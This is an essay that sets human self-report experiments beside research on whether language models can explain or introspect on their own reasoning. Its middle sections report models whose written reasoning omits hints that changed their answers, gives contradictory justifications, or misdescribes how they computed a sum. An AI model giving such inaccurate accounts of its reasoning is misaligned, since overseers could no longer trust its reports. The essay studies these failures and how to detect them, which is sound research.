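The host could ask his guest why she said "couch". Altman likewise said that people can ask Thompson to explain his thinking. But the guest's answer explains the word only if she knows what made her choose it. Psychologists have tested whether people know what causes their choices by influencing a choice and then asking the person for a reason. Researchers have started to do the same with language models.

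### Naming a detergent

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 81 students memorized a list of word pairs. Eight of the pairs were each meant to bring a particular word to mind later. For example, students who had learned "ocean–moon" should be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight pairs raised the share of students who gave the target word, on average from 10 to 20 per cent.

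The experimenters then asked the students why they had given each answer. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but almost nobody mentioned a pair as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box. When the experimenters asked directly whether the pairs could have had an effect, about a third said they probably had.

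Even that third may have been guessing. Nisbett and Wilson calculated an "awareness ratio" for each target word:

awareness ratio = students who reported an influence / (cued students who gave the word − uncued students who gave it)

The denominator is an estimate of how many students the pair influenced. Suppose 100 students learn the pair and 100 do not, and 20 of the first group and 10 of the second say "Tide". The pair then accounts for about 10 answers. If 5 students report its influence, the ratio is 50 per cent, and if 20 do, it is 200 per cent. The actual ratios ranged from 0 to 244 per cent. For some words, the pair had an influence that nobody reported, and for others, far more students reported an influence than the pair had probably affected.

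By the same arithmetic, about half of the students who gave a target word would have given it anyway, so "my mother uses Tide" may have been the right explanation for them. It may also have been partly right for the others, since "ocean–moon" is unlikely to bring "Tide" to mind in someone who doesn't know the brand. Nisbett and Wilson concede that people in their studies may often have been right that something else mattered more. But knowing the brand doesn't explain why "Tide" became more common after "ocean–moon". The experiment also can't show which students the pair influenced, because it only compares groups.

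### Explaining a choice one did not make

In other experiments, researchers know that a particular person's explanation is wrong. Michael Gazzaniga studied patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to control epilepsy. He and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to one patient's left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere. When asked to choose matching pictures, the patient pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left.

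The shovel went with the snow, which his speaking hemisphere had not seen, but he explained the choice by saying that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Psychologists call a sincere but false account a confabulation. Few people have had this operation, so the case shows that a person can confabulate in unusual circumstances, not how often people do.

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported a similar effect, which they called choice blindness, in people with intact brains. Participants saw pairs of photographs and picked the face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about a quarter of the switches. Some justified their choice by a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings, which could not have been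 their reason for choosing the other face.

This shows that people can produce a convincing reason without remembering one, but not that they invent their reasons when nobody has switched the photographs. People may also be easier to fool when they have only a weak preference, as a speaker probably does between "couch" and "sofa".

### Comparing a speaker with an outsider

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own choices as they would explain anyone else's, by judging which cause is plausible. If so, an outsider who knows the situation should guess the cause as well as the person who made the choice.

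Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a job application. They varied five facts about the applicant, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers judged her on four qualities and said how much each fact had influenced each judgement. Other people, who had not read the application, guessed how the facts would influence them. The table gives the correlations.

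| Judgement | Readers' reports with the true effects | Readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers were right about what had influenced their judgement of intelligence, but the outsiders' guesses were just as good, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. If the host could have guessed that his guest was copying him, her saying so would not meet this standard, even if it was true.

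Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that several of these studies used the wrong statistical tests. When they reanalysed the job-application data, they found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own mental processes. They also objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report.

One weakness is that each correlation in the table compares averages for only five facts. With five points, a correlation of −0.31 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.94 to 0.79. Averages can also hide differences between people, for example if the readers most influenced by the spilled coffee were also the ones who said so.

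Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can accurately report what they are attending to while they think aloud, and what they still remember immediately afterwards. People are less reliable about information they never attended to, and often infer it instead. The students who said "Tide" probably never had a thought about the ocean that they could have reported. Nisbett and Wilson's results are compatible with this, since Nisbett and Wilson asked their questions seconds or minutes later. They accepted that people might do better if someone told them to pay attention to a process and then interrupted them in the middle of it.

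The guest may or may not be able to say why she chose "couch", and her answer would sound the same in both cases. If the word simply came to her, the selection took a fraction of a second and left her little to report. If she paused, remembered that her host had said "couch" and decided to use his word, she could report that decision accurately.

### What models write about their reasoning

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added two numbers did not match the process they traced inside the model. The model correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. The attribution graph showed two parallel processes. One estimated the sum, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together, they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9 to get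 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to find its own way of doing the arithmetic. If so, its explanation resembles those of Nisbett and Bellows's readers, since an outsider who knew only how people add would have given the same one.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text could be more informative than a later explanation, because the model takes it as input while producing the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the reasoning mentions what changed an answer. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned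 the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 per cent.

This experiment is much like the one with "Tide", but the percentages are not comparable. A hint about the answer is easier to recognize as an influence than a word pair learned earlier. The models were also not asked what had influenced them, so they may have left out hints they could have reported.

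*Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which three reasoning models were much more faithful than models without reasoning training, meaning that their text better reflected what had led to the answer. But that study used only hints that appealed to the user's own opinion. Another study it cites found that a model's private reasoning may be more faithful than the answer it shows to the user.

Models can also write misleading reasoning when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for cases where a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions. For example, a model might say "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, say "yes" again when asked whether it is shorter, and defend each answer with different arguments. The arguments cannot both be good, which suggests that something else led to the "yes". Reasoning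 models did this less often, but their reasoning was not entirely faithful either.

Researchers can test whether the text affects the answer by cutting the text short, inserting a mistake or paraphrasing it. Suppose a model writes "The user said couch, so I'll use that word" and then uses "couch". If deleting the sentence makes "couch" much less likely, the sentence helped to cause the word, whether or not it was an accurate report when the model wrote it.

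### Planting a concept in a model

A model might make up reasons for its answers and still be able to notice something about its internal state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by putting a concept into the model and asking whether it noticed. The procedure had four steps:

1. He recorded the model's activations as it read "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for the same request about other words. The result was a list of numbers that represented "bread".
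2. He told the model that a researcher might inject a thought into its network.
3. On some trials, he added the list to the activations at one layer while the model was dealing with the question.
4. He asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

A model with "bread" added to its activations may say "bread" only because the word has become more likely. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model first said that it had noticed something, without yet mentioning the word, and then named the right concept. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials in which nothing was added, so the true rate was probably below 3 per cent.

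A positive report is therefore much more informative than a denial. Suppose half of the trials contain a concept, and the model reports one on 20 per cent of those and never on the others. After a denial, the probability that the trial contained a concept is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5), or 44 per cent, only slightly lower than the initial 50 per cent.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to word choice. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer as if the model had written it. Opus 4.1 then tended to disown the word as an accident. But when he also added the concept of bread to its activations from before the word, it tended to accept the word as its own. Whether it accepted the word therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, not just on the text. Johansson and Hall's participants, by contrast, often accepted a face they had not chosen without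 any such change to their brains. Lindsey's experiment tests whether a model can tell that it meant to write a word, but not whether it knows why.

### Replications and criticism

Other researchers repeated the injection experiment with models that anyone can download. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used large versions of Qwen and Llama, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) focused mainly on Gemma. The table gives their main results. The figures for Qwen and Llama come from the best layer for each measure and exclude incoherent answers.

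| Model | Noticed an injection | Noticed it and named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| The same Gemma model with its tendency to refuse requests removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 3 before training as an assistant | About 40% | Not compared here | 42.3% |

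The last row shows why false alarms matter. This version of Gemma reported an injected thought about as often without an injection as with one, so its reports didn't indicate whether a thought had been injected.

The models detected an injection much more often than they could name the injected concept. When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time, whatever Lederman and Mahowald had injected. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is, and they compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. The Gemma study supports part of this conclusion, because it found that detection and naming depend on largely separate mechanisms. Some features respond to the injection and suppress others that would normally make the model answer "no".

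The injection can also make a model answer "yes" to other questions. At one setting, Qwen answered in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It reported an injected thought more often at the same setting, so a general tendency to answer "yes" does not explain the whole effect. Accuracy also depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), giving a version of Llama a document about introspection lowered its accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, while a similar document helped Qwen models.

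In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question what the models detect. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations unchanged. Llama and Qwen models that had passed the original test often reported these trials as injections too. When the models could choose between a manipulated prompt, an injection and neither, Llama mostly chose an injection and Qwen mostly chose neither. The models may therefore detect something odd without detecting that someone has changed their internal state.

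Singh and colleagues also re-examined a test in which a model had to predict labels based on its own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input text did at least as well as the model. Like Nisbett and Bellows's outsiders, the classifier had no inside access, so the model's success did not show that it had inspected itself. Singh and colleagues conclude only that these tests have not shown that models can introspect, which leaves open whether they can.

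### Words a model is ready to say

Instead of injecting a concept, researchers can look for what a model could report if someone asked. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a method for this, which they call the Jacobian lens. It translates the activations at a middle layer into words that the model is disposed to say, either now or later:

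word scores = W · J · h

Here h is the list of numbers at the middle layer. J records how much a small change in each of those numbers would change the numbers at the final layer, at the same position or a later one. W turns the final numbers into scores for tokens, as at the end of any model. The method also rescales the numbers before applying W. Gurnee and colleagues averaged J over 1,000 texts so that it reflects what an activation usually makes the model ready to say, rather than its effect in one particular sentence.

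The lens picks out a small part of a model's activity, less than 10 per cent of the variance in any layer according to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic commissioned from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence, the lens showed 9 and then 7, although neither number appeared in the sentence.

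In one experiment, the lens showed "Spanish" while Claude was processing a Spanish passage. The researchers replaced this representation with the one for "French". Claude then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, but still continued the passage in Spanish. Its answer therefore depended on a representation that did not determine the language it wrote in.

Routine choices between "couch" and "sofa" may work in the same way. If they do, a model that explains why it wrote "couch" would be relying on information that had little to do with the choice. A deliberate choice could be different. If the lens showed "match" or "polite" before the model wrote "couch", and removing that representation made "couch" less likely, then one cause of the word would have been something the model could report. The lens is imperfect for this purpose because it finds only concepts that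 correspond to single tokens and misses some of what a model can report.

Dehaene and Naccache, whose theory of consciousness inspired the study, see a parallel between Claude's account of how it adds numbers and the explanations given by split-brain patients and by participants in the choice-blindness experiments. They think people can introspect, but mostly on slow, step-by-step thinking.

### Checking a report against its cause

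Researchers can usually check a person's explanation only by changing the circumstances. If guests tended to copy their hosts' words but denied it, some of them would be wrong, but nobody could say which. An engineer, however, can check a model's explanation in a single case by rerunning the conversation and inspecting the activations. Singh and colleagues see this as a reason to demand stronger evidence of introspection from models than psychologists can get from people.

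The existing figures are not a fair basis for judging whether people or models are better at explaining themselves. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them, although the researchers' own predictions of those influences were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Lindsey's models had to detect an interference that never occurs in ordinary use.

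A fairer test would give people and models the same task. Researchers could put "ocean–moon" in a list at the start of a prompt, ask the model for a detergent and then ask why it gave that answer. They could then remove only that pair and compare the probabilities of "Tide". If the probability fell from 0.2 to 0.1, they would know how much the pair had contributed to that answer. Nisbett and Wilson could only estimate this effect for a group. Researchers could also give the whole exchange to a different model and ask it to explain the answer. The first model's explanation would show self-knowledge only if it was more accurate than the other model's.

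### Uses of an explanation that is not the cause

Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 misdescribed its process, but it is still a good justification of the answer, because anyone can follow the steps and confirm that the sum is 95. Similarly, if an editor asks a model why it wrote "couch" and it replies that the rest of the article uses American English, the editor can check the article. If the claim is true, it is a good reason to keep the word, even if something else led the model to choose it.

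The guest's explanation is also evidence about her, even if she inferred it. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know private facts that an observer doesn't. The guest knows whether she remembers her host saying "couch" and whether she cares about matching his vocabulary. If she doesn't remember him saying it, politeness is a much less likely explanation.

A stated reason can also be a commitment, since the listener can hold the speaker to it later. A model's explanation does not bind it in other conversations, but training can connect what it says with what it does. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better in uninterrupted conversations, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" appeared in the lens during those conversations, and removing the corresponding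 representations undid most of the improvement.
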